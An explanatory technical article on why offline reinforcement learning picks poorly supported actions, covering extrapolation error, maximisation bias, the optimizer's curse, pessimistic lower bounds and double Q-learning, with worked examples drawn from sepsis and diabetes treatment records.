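# Why batch reinforcement learning can return policies that its data barely supports

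## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An algorithm searches for a rule, called a policy, that picks an action in each situation to collect as much reward as possible over time. Usually the algorithm gathers its own data by acting in a game or a simulator and observing the results. In batch reinforcement learning, which most recent authors call offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm has to produce a policy from a fixed dataset of past decisions and outcomes and cannot collect more.

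Learning from a fixed dataset suits fields where experiments are costly or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) mentions clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, where people are part of the environment and are hard to simulate accurately.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a condition in which an infection leads to organ dysfunction. Every four hours, doctors had to choose among 25 combinations of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Gottesman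 and colleagues attribute this to the data. Most of the sickest patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. Doctors had rarely or never left such patients untreated, so the records contained almost no evidence against a high estimate of how well that would work. This explanation is an interpretation of the tendency they observed, and they did not present it as the result of a controlled test.

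Medical datasets often include treatments that clinicians rarely chose. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) report how often each of 13 treatment options was chosen across 1,302,461 visits in a Singapore diabetes registry. The most common option accounts for 64.0% of visits and the least common for 0.01%, or roughly 130 visits. The range is narrower in their sepsis data, from 27.1% to 1.9%, but these shares are taken over all patients, and even an option with a 1.9% share may be missing for patients in a particular condition.

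On the diabetes data, a standard value-based method (a double deep Q-network) matched the doctors' decisions in only 1.5% of visits. A method that penalises high values for unfamiliar actions matched them in 62.5%. Differing from the doctors isn't necessarily a mistake, since they left treatment unchanged in about half of the visits where blood sugar was above target, perhaps out of inertia. But the standard method also complied less often with four prescribing-safety rules, with rates of 88.1% to 94.3%, compared with at least 98.1% for the doctors.

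### States, actions and values

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state $s$, the decision-maker takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the system moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. In the sepsis example, the state summarises a patient's measurements, the action is one of the 25 dose combinations, and $s'$ is the patient's condition four hours later. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if not.

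A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its quality depends on the return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A policy $\pi$ has expected return $J(\pi)$, with future rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ that is at least 0 and less than 1. Gottesman and colleagues set the final reward at +100 or −100 and $\gamma$ at 0.95. A patient who survives after 13 steps, the cohort average, then contributes $0.95^{13} \times 100$, or about 51. With a mortality of 21%, the doctors' own policy has an expected return of about 30. The discount factor and the rewards are design choices. For example, Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained their policies on records from the same database with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of +100 for survival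 and 0 for death. Theoretical work often assumes rewards between 0 and some $R_{\max}$, so no return can exceed $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return when the policy followed after $a$ is optimal. The greedy policy for $Q^*$, which takes the action with the highest value in every state, is therefore optimal. Value-based algorithms estimate a Q-function from data and then act greedily on the estimate.

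### What the data cover

The dataset consists of $n$ transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ produced by a behaviour policy $\pi_b$. In a hospital, $\pi_b$ combines the decisions of many doctors, and nobody has recorded its probabilities. Sun and Tang estimated it from the actions doctors had taken for the patients in the most similar states.

The behaviour distribution $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that a transition in the data has state $s$ and action $a$. It is the product of how common the state is and how often the behaviour policy takes the action there:

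$$\mu(s,a) = \mu(s)\,\pi_b(a \mid s)$$

A state-action pair can therefore be rare because doctors seldom choose that action, or because few patients ever reach that state. Much of the theory treats the transitions as independent draws from $\mu$. Jiang and Xie adopt this assumption as a simplification. Real records are whole patient histories, and the steps in a history depend on one another.

A new policy visits states and actions with different frequencies. Its occupancy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair:

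$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies add up to one. The density ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ compares how much a policy visits a pair with how much data there is on it. Under Jiang and Xie's convention, the ratio is zero when both terms are zero, and infinite when the policy visits a pair that has probability zero under $\mu$. A pair has support if the data can contain it at all, whereas coverage is a matter of degree and is poor when the density ratio is high.

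A hypothetical dataset holds 10,000 transitions, with two states (moderately ill and severely ill) and two actions (treatment and minimal treatment). Policy A treats everyone, while Policy B treats the moderately ill and gives the severely ill minimal treatment.

| State and action | Records | $\mu$ | Occupancy, A | Ratio, A | Occupancy, B | Ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, minimal | 5,000 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
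| Moderate, treat | 3,000 | 0.300 | 0.80 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Severe, treat | 1,990 | 0.199 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe, minimal | 10 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 250 |

Policy B spends a quarter of its time on a state-action pair with only ten records, so the pair is inside the support but very poorly covered. Severely ill patients in this example stay ill for longer when they go untreated, so B spends 0.25 of its time in the severe state, compared with 0.20 for A. Occupancy depends on how patients respond to treatment as well as on the policy, so an algorithm that doesn't know those responses can't compute the last column exactly. The concentrability coefficient $C$ is an upper bound on the density ratio, classically taken over every possible policy. Here B alone makes $C$ at least 250, however well the data cover A.

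### Fitted Q iteration and fitted policy iteration

The value of a decision equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Two operators express this for any candidate function $f(s,a)$. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, define both as expectations. Written out as sums, with $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that $s'$ comes next, they are

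$$(\mathcal{T}f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} f(s',a')$$

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,f(s',a')$$

The Bellman optimality operator $\mathcal{T}$ uses the next action with the highest value under $f$, while the Bellman evaluation operator $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ uses the next action chosen by $\pi$. $\mathcal{T}$ leaves only $Q^*$ unchanged, and $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ leaves only $Q^\pi$ unchanged. Each exact application of either operator multiplies the largest error in $f$ by at most $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to $Q^*$ or $Q^\pi$, respectively, from any starting point.

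A dataset permits only an approximation of these operators, in which an average over recorded next states replaces the expectation. Approximate value iteration repeatedly applies the estimated optimality update. Approximate policy iteration alternates between estimating a policy's value and switching to the greedy policy for that estimate. When there are too many states for a table, regression estimates the values by picking a function from a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all neural networks of a certain design.

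Fitted Q iteration (FQI) is approximate value iteration with regression. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 2005 papers by Ernst and co-authors and by Riedmiller.

1. Choose a starting function $f_0$ in $\mathcal{F}$, such as zero everywhere.
2. For every recorded transition $i$, compute a target $y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} f_k(s'_i, a')$. If the patient's record ends there, the target is just $r_i$.
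3. Regress the targets on the recorded states and actions: let $f_{k+1}$ be the function in $\mathcal{F}$ with the smallest average of $(f(s_i,a_i) - y_i)^2$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds $K$.
5. Return the greedy policy $\hat\pi(s) = \arg\max_a f_K(s,a)$.

The algorithm takes a maximum over all actions in two places, when it computes the targets and when it derives the final policy. But the regression in step 3 fits the function only at state-action pairs that occur in the data. In the invented dataset, the current estimate for a severely ill patient might be 10 for treatment, based on 1,990 records, and 40 for minimal treatment, based on ten. Every transition that leads to the severe state with no immediate reward would then get a target of $0.95 \times 40 = 38$, compared with 9.5 if the target used the better-documented action.

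If a pair has no records, its entry in a table keeps its initial value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proved that Q-learning on a fixed batch converges to the optimal values of a different decision process. That process is built from the transition counts in the batch, and taking an unrecorded action in it ends the episode and gives that action's initial value as the reward. A neural network instead extrapolates a value from other pairs, and the squared error in step 3 has no term that penalises a wrong value for the missing pair. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

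Fitted policy iteration (FPI) separates evaluation from improvement.

1. Choose a starting policy $\pi_0$.
2. Evaluate the current policy $\pi_k$. Starting from some $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$, compute targets $y_i = r_i + \gamma\sum_{a'} \pi_k(a' \mid s'_i)\,f(s'_i,a')$, regress them on the recorded pairs $(s_i,a_i)$, and repeat with the new function until it settles. Call the result $f_{k+1}$.
3. Improve the policy: $\pi_{k+1}(s) = \arg\max_a f_{k+1}(s,a)$.
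4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return the last policy.

There is no maximum in the evaluation targets, which might seem to make FPI safer. The protection lasts for one round at most. After the first improvement, $\pi_k$ is itself the product of a maximum over estimates, and the next evaluation computes its targets from the actions that this maximum selected. (Either algorithm can also diverge, with estimates that grow without bound, but a bad choice between finite estimates needs no divergence.)

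### Why new data can correct an overestimate

An online learner can correct an estimate that is too high for an untried action. The greedy policy takes the action, the result enters the data, and the next regression lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimating unknown actions can even help online, because it leads to useful exploration. In batch learning, the error remains. The policy may prefer minimal treatment for every severely ill patient, but no such patient receives it during training, and the algorithm fits the same ten records in each round.

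Many algorithms labeled "off-policy" still depend on new data to correct their errors. Levine and colleagues describe the classic setup, in which the algorithm trains on stored transitions but keeps adding new ones from its latest policy. When the same algorithm runs on a fixed dataset, it gets no new evidence about the actions its policy now chooses.

Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, called the online correction "corrective feedback" and studied when it works. It works in a bandit problem, where decisions don't affect later states, because choosing an overrated action reveals its true reward. With bootstrapping, where the training target includes an estimate of the next state's value, it can fail even online. Visiting a state doesn't correct its estimated value if the error comes from a later state that the policy seldom reaches. They illustrate this with a small tree of seven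 states that has rewards only at the ends of the branches. The policy visits the states near the root most often, but the wrong values are at the ends, which it visits least. Online data collection therefore makes correction possible but doesn't guarantee it, while batch learning offers no opportunity for it.

Liu and colleagues write that the maximum in the Bellman operator may pick state-action pairs in areas with "limited but rewarding samples", which can lead to overly optimistic value estimates and to policies that perform poorly. They add that this can happen even when the data support a good policy well, as is often the case in medicine, where doctors make sensible decisions often and decisions with a poor prognosis rarely. In the invented dataset, nearly 5,000 records bear on policy A's choices, but an algorithm that maximises over the estimates can still return policy B because ten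 or fewer patients happened to do well.

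## How the maximum selects actions with few samples

The same mistake can occur in a single decision with no later states. Suppose an algorithm has to choose one of 21 actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. The dataset has 1,000 samples of one action, with a mean reward of 0.6. It has only two samples of each of the other 20 actions, which each have a true mean reward of 0.3. The algorithm chooses the action with the highest average recorded reward.

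When each reward is 1 with probability $p$, an average of $n$ independent rewards has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. That is about 0.015 for the common action and 0.32 for a rare one. With two samples, the average can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A rare action has a perfect record with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so the probability that at least one of the twenty does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.09)^{20} = 1 - 0.91^{20} \approx 0.85$$

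In those 85% of datasets, the greedy choice is a rare action with an estimate of 1.0 and a true mean of 0.3. In the rest, no rare action averages more than 0.5, and the algorithm picks the common action. Averaged over all datasets of this kind, the chosen action has an estimate of 0.94 and a true mean of 0.35. The behaviour policy did better, with an average reward of about 0.59, because it took the common action in 1,000 of 1,040 cases. A policy that always takes the same rare action has a density ratio of 520 for that action.

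A third sample of each rare action would make the choice worse. A rare action has a 0.216 probability of succeeding at least twice in three samples, which is enough to beat 0.6, so the chance that at least one does rises to 99%. Making this unlikely takes many more samples. With 50 per rare action, the chance that any of them averages 0.6 or more is below 0.25%.

Having few samples makes an action's estimate more variable without raising it on average. But the maximum is the highest estimate, so it tends to come from an action whose noisy estimate happens to be too high. For example, say 21 actions have the same true value, and one estimate is exact while the other twenty have independent errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The exact estimate is the highest only if all twenty errors are negative, which has about a one in a million chance. If all 21 estimates were equally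 noisy, each action would be selected one time in 21.

The greedy choice can be wrong even with a large dataset, because some actions may still have few samples. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove this even when the behaviour policy takes the best action at least 91% of the time. For every dataset size of 500 or more, and any loss below 0.3, there is a problem in which the greedy choice loses at least that much in expectation. The problem may differ for each dataset size. In a fixed problem where every action has some chance of appearing in the data, the greedy choice eventually becomes correct as the dataset grows.

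### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

An algorithm can allow for sample size by ranking actions on a value that they probably exceed. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true mean. For $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1, with average $\hat Q$ and true mean $Q$,

$$\Pr(\hat Q - Q \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives a margin to subtract from the average. The result is a lower confidence bound:

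$$\hat Q - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With $\delta = 0.001$ for each action, the example looks like this:

| | Common action | Rare action with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,000 | 2 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Margin | 0.06 | 1.31 |
| Lower bound | 0.54 | −0.31 |
| True mean | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The maximum now selects the common action. A lower bound of −0.31 is uninformative because rewards can't be negative. A rare action would need 17 successes in 17 trials to be selected instead.

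Hoeffding's inequality applies to an action fixed in advance, but the algorithm uses the data to pick its action, so the bounds have to hold for all 21 actions at once. Their failure probabilities add up to at most 0.021, so with a probability of at least 97.9% every true mean is above its bound, including that of the chosen action. Jiang and Xie describe the same step, called a union bound, for ordinary supervised learning. Making $\delta$ small enough to cover all the actions widens the margin only modestly, because the margin depends on $\delta$ only through the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

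This rule is the simplest form of pessimism, and it isn't always the better choice. If the rare actions had a true mean of 0.9, the greedy algorithm would almost certainly pick one and earn 0.9, while the lower bound would keep the algorithm on the common action at 0.6. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares greedy and pessimistic rules with an optimistic rule that ranks actions by an upper bound. For fixed sample counts, all three have the best possible worst-case loss, up to logarithmic factors. But the worst case depends on the least-sampled action, so if that action has two samples, the guaranteed limit on loss for all three rules is far above 1, the largest loss possible.

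Their bounds for individual problems separate the rules better. Number the $k$ actions from best to worst, and let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in true mean between action $i$ and the best. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the expected losses satisfy

$$\text{greedy:}\quad \min_i\left(\Delta_i + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n_i}\ln\tfrac{k}{\delta}} + \max_{j>i}\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n_j}\ln\tfrac{k}{\delta}}\right) + \delta$$

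$$\text{lower bound:}\quad \min_i\left(\Delta_i + \sqrt{\tfrac{8}{n_i}\ln\tfrac{k}{\delta}}\right) + \delta$$

where each expression is an upper limit on the loss. The greedy limit has an extra term for the least-sampled action among those worse than $i$. Plenty of data on one good action is enough for the lower-bound rule, whereas the greedy rule also needs plenty of data on every action below it. In the 21-action example, that extra term comes from actions with two samples.

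Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 actions. The lower-bound rule did best when the behaviour policy mostly chose the best action or a nearly best one, while the optimistic rule did best when the nearly best actions had few samples. Records from competent doctors should usually resemble the first case, except when doctors seldom try a good treatment.

### Maximisation bias and the optimizer's curse

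Greedy choice leads to overestimates even when every estimate is unbiased. Let $Q(a)$ be the true value of action $a$ and $\hat Q(a)$ an estimate that is correct on average. The largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for any particular action, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_b \hat Q(b)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(a)\right] = Q(a)$$

Since this holds for every $a$, it holds for the best action:

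$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_b \hat Q(b)\right] \ge \max_a Q(a)$$

The inequality is strict if some other action sometimes has a higher estimate than the best one. The difference between the two sides is the maximisation bias. The argument doesn't require independent errors or equal sample sizes.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated this bias for Q-learning. They assumed independent errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and $n$ actions with equal true values. The largest of $n$ such errors averages

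$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

which is a third of $\varepsilon$ for two actions and two thirds for five. The target for the previous state then contains $\gamma$ times this amount. If the true values differ so much that the best action always has the highest estimate, the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in navigation tasks, where several movements are often about equally good, and a small one in games with few good moves. They attributed the errors to function approximation, but the algebra is the same when the errors come from small samples.

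A decision-maker also cares about the true value of the action actually chosen, which may be lower than that of the best action. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action and $a^*$ the best one. Then

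$$\hat Q(\hat a) - Q(\hat a) \ge \hat Q(a^*) - Q(a^*)$$

because $\hat a$ has the higher estimate and $a^*$ has the higher true value. The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side can't average less than zero.

In the 21-action example, the expected disappointment is 0.94 − 0.35, or about 0.59. Maximisation bias accounts for 0.34 of it, the difference between the average maximum of 0.94 and the best true mean of 0.6. The remaining 0.25 is the reward lost by choosing worse actions. In fitted Q iteration, the bias inflates the training targets, while the bad choice ends up in the final policy.

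Smith and Winkler worked through cases where all estimates are equally noisy, with normally distributed errors. Ben-Haim reproduces their figures for options of equal true value, where the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment falls only to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

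Shared errors reduce the disappointment. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If they are identical, both estimates are too high only half the time, so the selected estimate is correct on average. An error that affects every action in a state equally therefore doesn't change which action is selected, but errors specific to rare actions do affect the choice.

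Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with a prior expectation and gives the estimate more weight when there is more data. With only two samples, the choice of prior matters a lot. A prior that treats every mean between 0 and 1 as equally likely has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the record. A rare action with two successes then has an adjusted estimate of 3/4, which is still higher than the common action's 0.6. A more sceptical prior, worth ten extra samples with three successes, lowers the adjusted estimate to 5/12, or about 0.42, so the maximum selects the common action.

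If the prior is correct, the action with the highest adjusted estimate is, on average, as good as estimated. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves in its appendix that this greedy choice also has the smallest expected loss of any policy, including pessimistic ones, averaged over both the prior and the data. So greedy choice can be the right rule when the estimates already account for sample size.

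Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's analysis is hierarchical, which means that it estimates each option partly from data on related options. In the example, the twenty rare actions have 40 samples between them, with about 12 successes, so their pooled average is about 0.3. Two successes in two samples then looks like luck. But pooling works only if the rare actions are similar, and it would pull down the estimate of a single excellent action among nineteen poor ones.

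### What double Q-learning removes

The maximum overestimates because it uses the same samples to select an action and to value it. Importance sampling, which reweights recorded outcomes to evaluate a different policy, has the same problem if the evaluation reuses the two lucky samples. Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), proposed using separate samples for the two jobs:

1. Divide the samples at random into two sets, A and B, and average each action's rewards separately in each set.
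2. Find the action with the highest average in A.
3. Use that action's average in B as the estimate of its value.

Chance errors that raise an action's estimate in A don't affect its estimate in B, so the estimate from B is correct on average for the selected action. That action's true value can't exceed the best action's, so the estimate from B tends to understate the best action's value rather than overstate it.

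Suppose the split in the 21-action example puts one sample of each rare action in A and the other in B. The probability that at least one rare action has an average of 1 in A is $1 - 0.7^{20}$, or 99.9%. The selected action's sample in B is 1 only 30% of the time, so its estimate from B averages 0.3, its true mean. But the selection is worse than it was without the split, because A has half as many samples.

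Double Q-learning applies this idea to a sequence of decisions. It keeps two tables, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and each update changes one of them, chosen at random. An update to $Q_A$ uses the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q_B\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s', a')\right)$$

and an update to $Q_B$ swaps the roles. To choose actions in his experiments, van Hasselt averaged the two tables. For a single decision with evenly split samples, that average is the same as the original average over all samples. The algorithm would again choose a rare action in 85% of datasets. The correction reaches the values used in training targets, while the final choice still depends on the same small samples.

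Van Hasselt tested the method on roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option of walking away for \$0. Nearly every \$1 bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 trials, ordinary Q-learning valued the bets at more than \$22 or at nearly \$10, depending on how quickly its learning rate declined. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner. Each trial updated every action, so poor coverage played no part in these overestimates. (They also include the effect of repeated updates, since each target contains the overestimated value of the next play.)

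A method can find better policies without estimating values more accurately. In a small grid world with random rewards, double Q-learning found clearly better policies than Q-learning, although its value estimate for the starting state was about as far from the true value.

Double Q-learning can't supply missing data. The argument for it requires two unbiased estimates of each action's value, made from separate sets of samples. If an action has one sample, only one set contains it. If it has none, both tables keep their initial values for that action. Two neural networks used instead of tables would both extrapolate, often from the same neighbouring data, and can make the same error. Van Hasselt proved that the method converges to optimal values only if the algorithm tries every state-action pair infinitely often, which a fixed dataset rules out. The double deep Q-network that rarely matched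 the doctors' decisions on the diabetes data used a version of the correction for neural networks.

### Variance, selection bias and extrapolation

People often use "overestimation" for three errors with different causes. Variance is the random error in an estimate from a small sample. Selection bias, also called maximisation bias, arises when an algorithm picks the highest of several such estimates. Extrapolation error occurs when an action has no samples, so its estimate comes from an initial value or from data on other actions.

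If we add to the example a 22nd action that the behaviour policy never takes, and collect 100 times as much data with the same policy, each rare action has 200 samples and its standard error falls from 0.32 to 0.032. Selection bias nearly disappears too, because a rare action then has almost no chance of averaging 0.6. But the 22nd action still has no samples, so a greedy algorithm never chooses it if the table's initial value is 0 and always chooses it if the initial value is 1, whatever its true reward.

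Variance and selection bias both shrink with more data, but selection bias also depends on how many actions are compared. With five rare actions instead of twenty, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 38%. With a hundred, a perfect record is almost certain, although the variance of each estimate is unchanged. Estimating the chosen action's value from two fresh samples would remove the selection bias but leave as much variance as before.

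Fujimoto and colleagues use the term "extrapolation error" more broadly, to cover errors for rare pairs as well as missing ones. They list three causes: absent data, recorded transitions that don't match the true transition probabilities, and a regression that gives most weight to pairs common in the data rather than pairs the policy will visit. They also point out that the error isn't necessarily positive. Extrapolation may make a network's values too high for some missing actions and too low for others. The maximum then selects the high values, so the resulting estimate is too high.

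We can't tell from a strange recommendation alone whether a noisy estimate or extrapolation caused it. In the sepsis records, doctors had rarely or never left the sickest patients untreated. If they had done so a few times, the estimate for no treatment is noisy, and records from more hospitals with the same habits could improve it. Those records wouldn't help if doctors never did so, because the estimate would still be extrapolated.

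### Sparse directions in linear regression

With function approximation, counting the samples of each action is no longer enough, because every estimate draws on data about other actions. In linear regression, one can calculate the effect exactly. Describe each state-action pair by a vector of features $\phi$, and assume that its true value is $\phi^\top w$ for some unknown weights $w$. Put the feature vectors of the recorded pairs in the rows of a matrix $\Phi$. The observed targets are $y = \Phi w + e$, where the errors $e$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Least squares gives

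$$\hat w = (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top y = w + (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top e$$

The covariance of $\hat w$ is therefore $\sigma^2(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$, and the variance of the estimated value at $\phi$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi^\top\hat w) = \sigma^2\,\phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi$$

If every action has its own feature, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is a diagonal matrix of sample counts, and the variance for an action with $n$ samples is $\sigma^2/n$, as for a simple average. The formula applies to one regression with fixed targets. In fitted Q iteration the targets contain estimates, so the formula describes only a single round.

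Suppose two features represent the doses of two drugs, with +1 for high and −1 for low. Doctors almost always raise or lower them together. Of 1,000 records, 499 have both doses high, 499 have both low, and one record has each of the two mixed combinations. Then

$$\Phi^\top\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 1000 & 996 \\ 996 & 1000 \end{pmatrix}$$

When both doses are high, $\phi = (1, 1)$ and the variance is $2\sigma^2/1996$, or about $0.001\sigma^2$. For a mixed combination, $\phi = (1, -1)$ and the variance is $2\sigma^2/4 = 0.5\sigma^2$, almost 500 times as large. Each drug looks well covered on its own, with 500 records at each dose, but the data contain very little information about the difference between the two drugs' effects.

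Now let $\sigma = 1$ and let both weights be 0.5, so that the true value is 1 when both doses are high and 0 for either mixed combination. The two mixed estimates have opposite signs because $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ point in opposite directions, so the error always raises one of them. With normally distributed errors, a mixed combination has the highest estimate in about 16% of datasets. In those datasets, the greedy choice has a true value of 0 and an estimate above 1.

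If the two mixed records were replaced by ordinary ones, one with both doses high and one with both low, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ would have no inverse. However many ordinary records there were, they would determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference, so any estimate for the mixed combinations would fit equally well. A common convention is to pick the smallest weights that fit, which makes them equal and gives both mixed combinations a value of 0, whatever their true values.

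In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) simulated linear regression with different numbers of observations. With more observations, the fitted line was closer to the true one and the confidence band was narrower. The variance formula predicts this when new observations cover the relevant direction and the true relationship is linear.

A pair's estimate can have a small variance even if the pair is absent from the data. Doubling both high doses gives $\phi = (2, 2)$, which lies in the well-covered direction. The formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.06 around an expected estimate of 2, so a greedy algorithm that could use this dose would choose it over everything in the records. The estimate is sound if the value is linear, but badly wrong if the double dose is toxic. In that case, more records at the usual doses would only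 narrow the interval around the wrong value.

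## How bootstrapping spreads an overestimate from rare states

A lucky sample can inflate the estimated values of states many steps before it. Consider a chain of ten states with two actions in each, leave and advance. Leaving state 1 ends the episode with a reward of 0.5, and leaving any later state ends it with 0. Advancing leads to the next state, except in state 10, where it ends the episode with a reward that is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. We can set $\gamma = 1$ because every episode ends within ten steps. From state 1, the best policy leaves immediately and earns 0.5, while a policy that always advances earns 0.3 on average.

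The behaviour policy advances with probability 1/2 in every state, so one episode in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ completes the chain. The algorithm is value iteration with a separate table entry for each state-action pair, so function approximation plays no part. Entries without records stay at 0, and the algorithm leaves if the two actions have equal values. It then advances from state 1 exactly when more than half of the completed episodes in the data paid 1. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this mistake:

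| Episodes in the dataset | Chance that any episode completes the chain | Chance of wrongly advancing, if one does | Overall chance of wrongly advancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 29% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 23% | 14% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 7% | 7% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

### Tracing one lucky episode

Suppose that one of 1,000 episodes completes the chain and happens to pay 1. In the first round of value iteration, the entry for advancing from state 10 becomes 1 and the entry for leaving state 1 becomes 0.5. All other entries remain 0. In the second round, the entry for advancing from state 9 also becomes 1, because its target is the highest value in state 10. Each round carries the value one state further back. In the tenth round it reaches the entry for advancing from state 1, and the greedy policy switches from leaving to advancing, which has an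 estimated value of 1 but a true value of 0.3.

About 500 episodes in this dataset contain the overrated pair, advancing from state 1, but they show only that advancing leads to state 2. The estimate of what happens after that depends on a single episode. If we mistook the 500 records for independent samples of the return, Hoeffding's inequality would give a confidence margin of about 0.08 (with $\delta = 0.001$), and the lower bound of 0.92 would still favour advancing. A margin based on sample size therefore has to be applied at state 10, where the sample is small.

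The average return of those 500 episodes is only 0.002, because 499 of them earned nothing. Bootstrapping replaces that average with the value of the best continuation. This is usually an advantage, because it lets an algorithm combine good decisions from different episodes into a policy that no single episode followed in full. In the chain, taking the maximum at each state amounts to assuming that the policy will advance again, so the one lucky return of 1 gives the start state an estimated value of 1.

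Policy iteration makes the same mistake at its second improvement. If it begins by evaluating the behaviour policy, advancing from state 1 has a value of 0.002, and the first improved policy correctly leaves there. In states 2 to 10, that policy advances, because advancing has a positive value and leaving has a value of 0. The second evaluation therefore gives advancing from state 1 a value of 1, and the second improved policy advances there too.

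The usual version of double Q-learning doesn't block this error when it replays a fixed dataset many times. It picks one of its two tables at random for each update, so both are eventually updated with the reward from the same lucky episode. Permanently assigning each episode to one table would block the error, because only that table would be updated with the lucky reward. The other would still value advancing from state 10 at 0.

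Overestimates can also accumulate along the way. Imagine ten states in a row, each with two equally good actions that lead to the same next state. If the errors in the estimated rewards are independent and spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the formula from Thrun and Schwartz gives a maximisation bias of $\varepsilon/3$ in each state. With $\gamma = 1$, the estimate at the start is too high by $10\varepsilon/3$ on average, although no single reward estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$. In a state that always leads back to itself, a bias of $b$ per step adds up to

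$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

or $20b$ when $\gamma = 0.95$. The total is finite, but it can be much larger than any of the sampling errors behind it.

### Why more data first makes the policy worse

With 100 episodes, the algorithm usually leaves because no episode has completed the chain. The entry for the unrecorded final step is 0, the lowest possible return, so missing data can't make the algorithm continue. With more data, one or two episodes are likely to finish. If only one does, it succeeds 30% of the time, and that single success is enough to cause the mistake. With ten times as much data again, about ten episodes complete the chain, and their average return is usually close enough to 0.3 to avoid the mistake.

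The risk therefore peaks between these extremes, at around 16% for datasets of about 2,000 episodes, which contain two completions on average. Doubling the dataset from 1,000 to 2,000 episodes makes the learned policy worse on average, even though every new record is correct.

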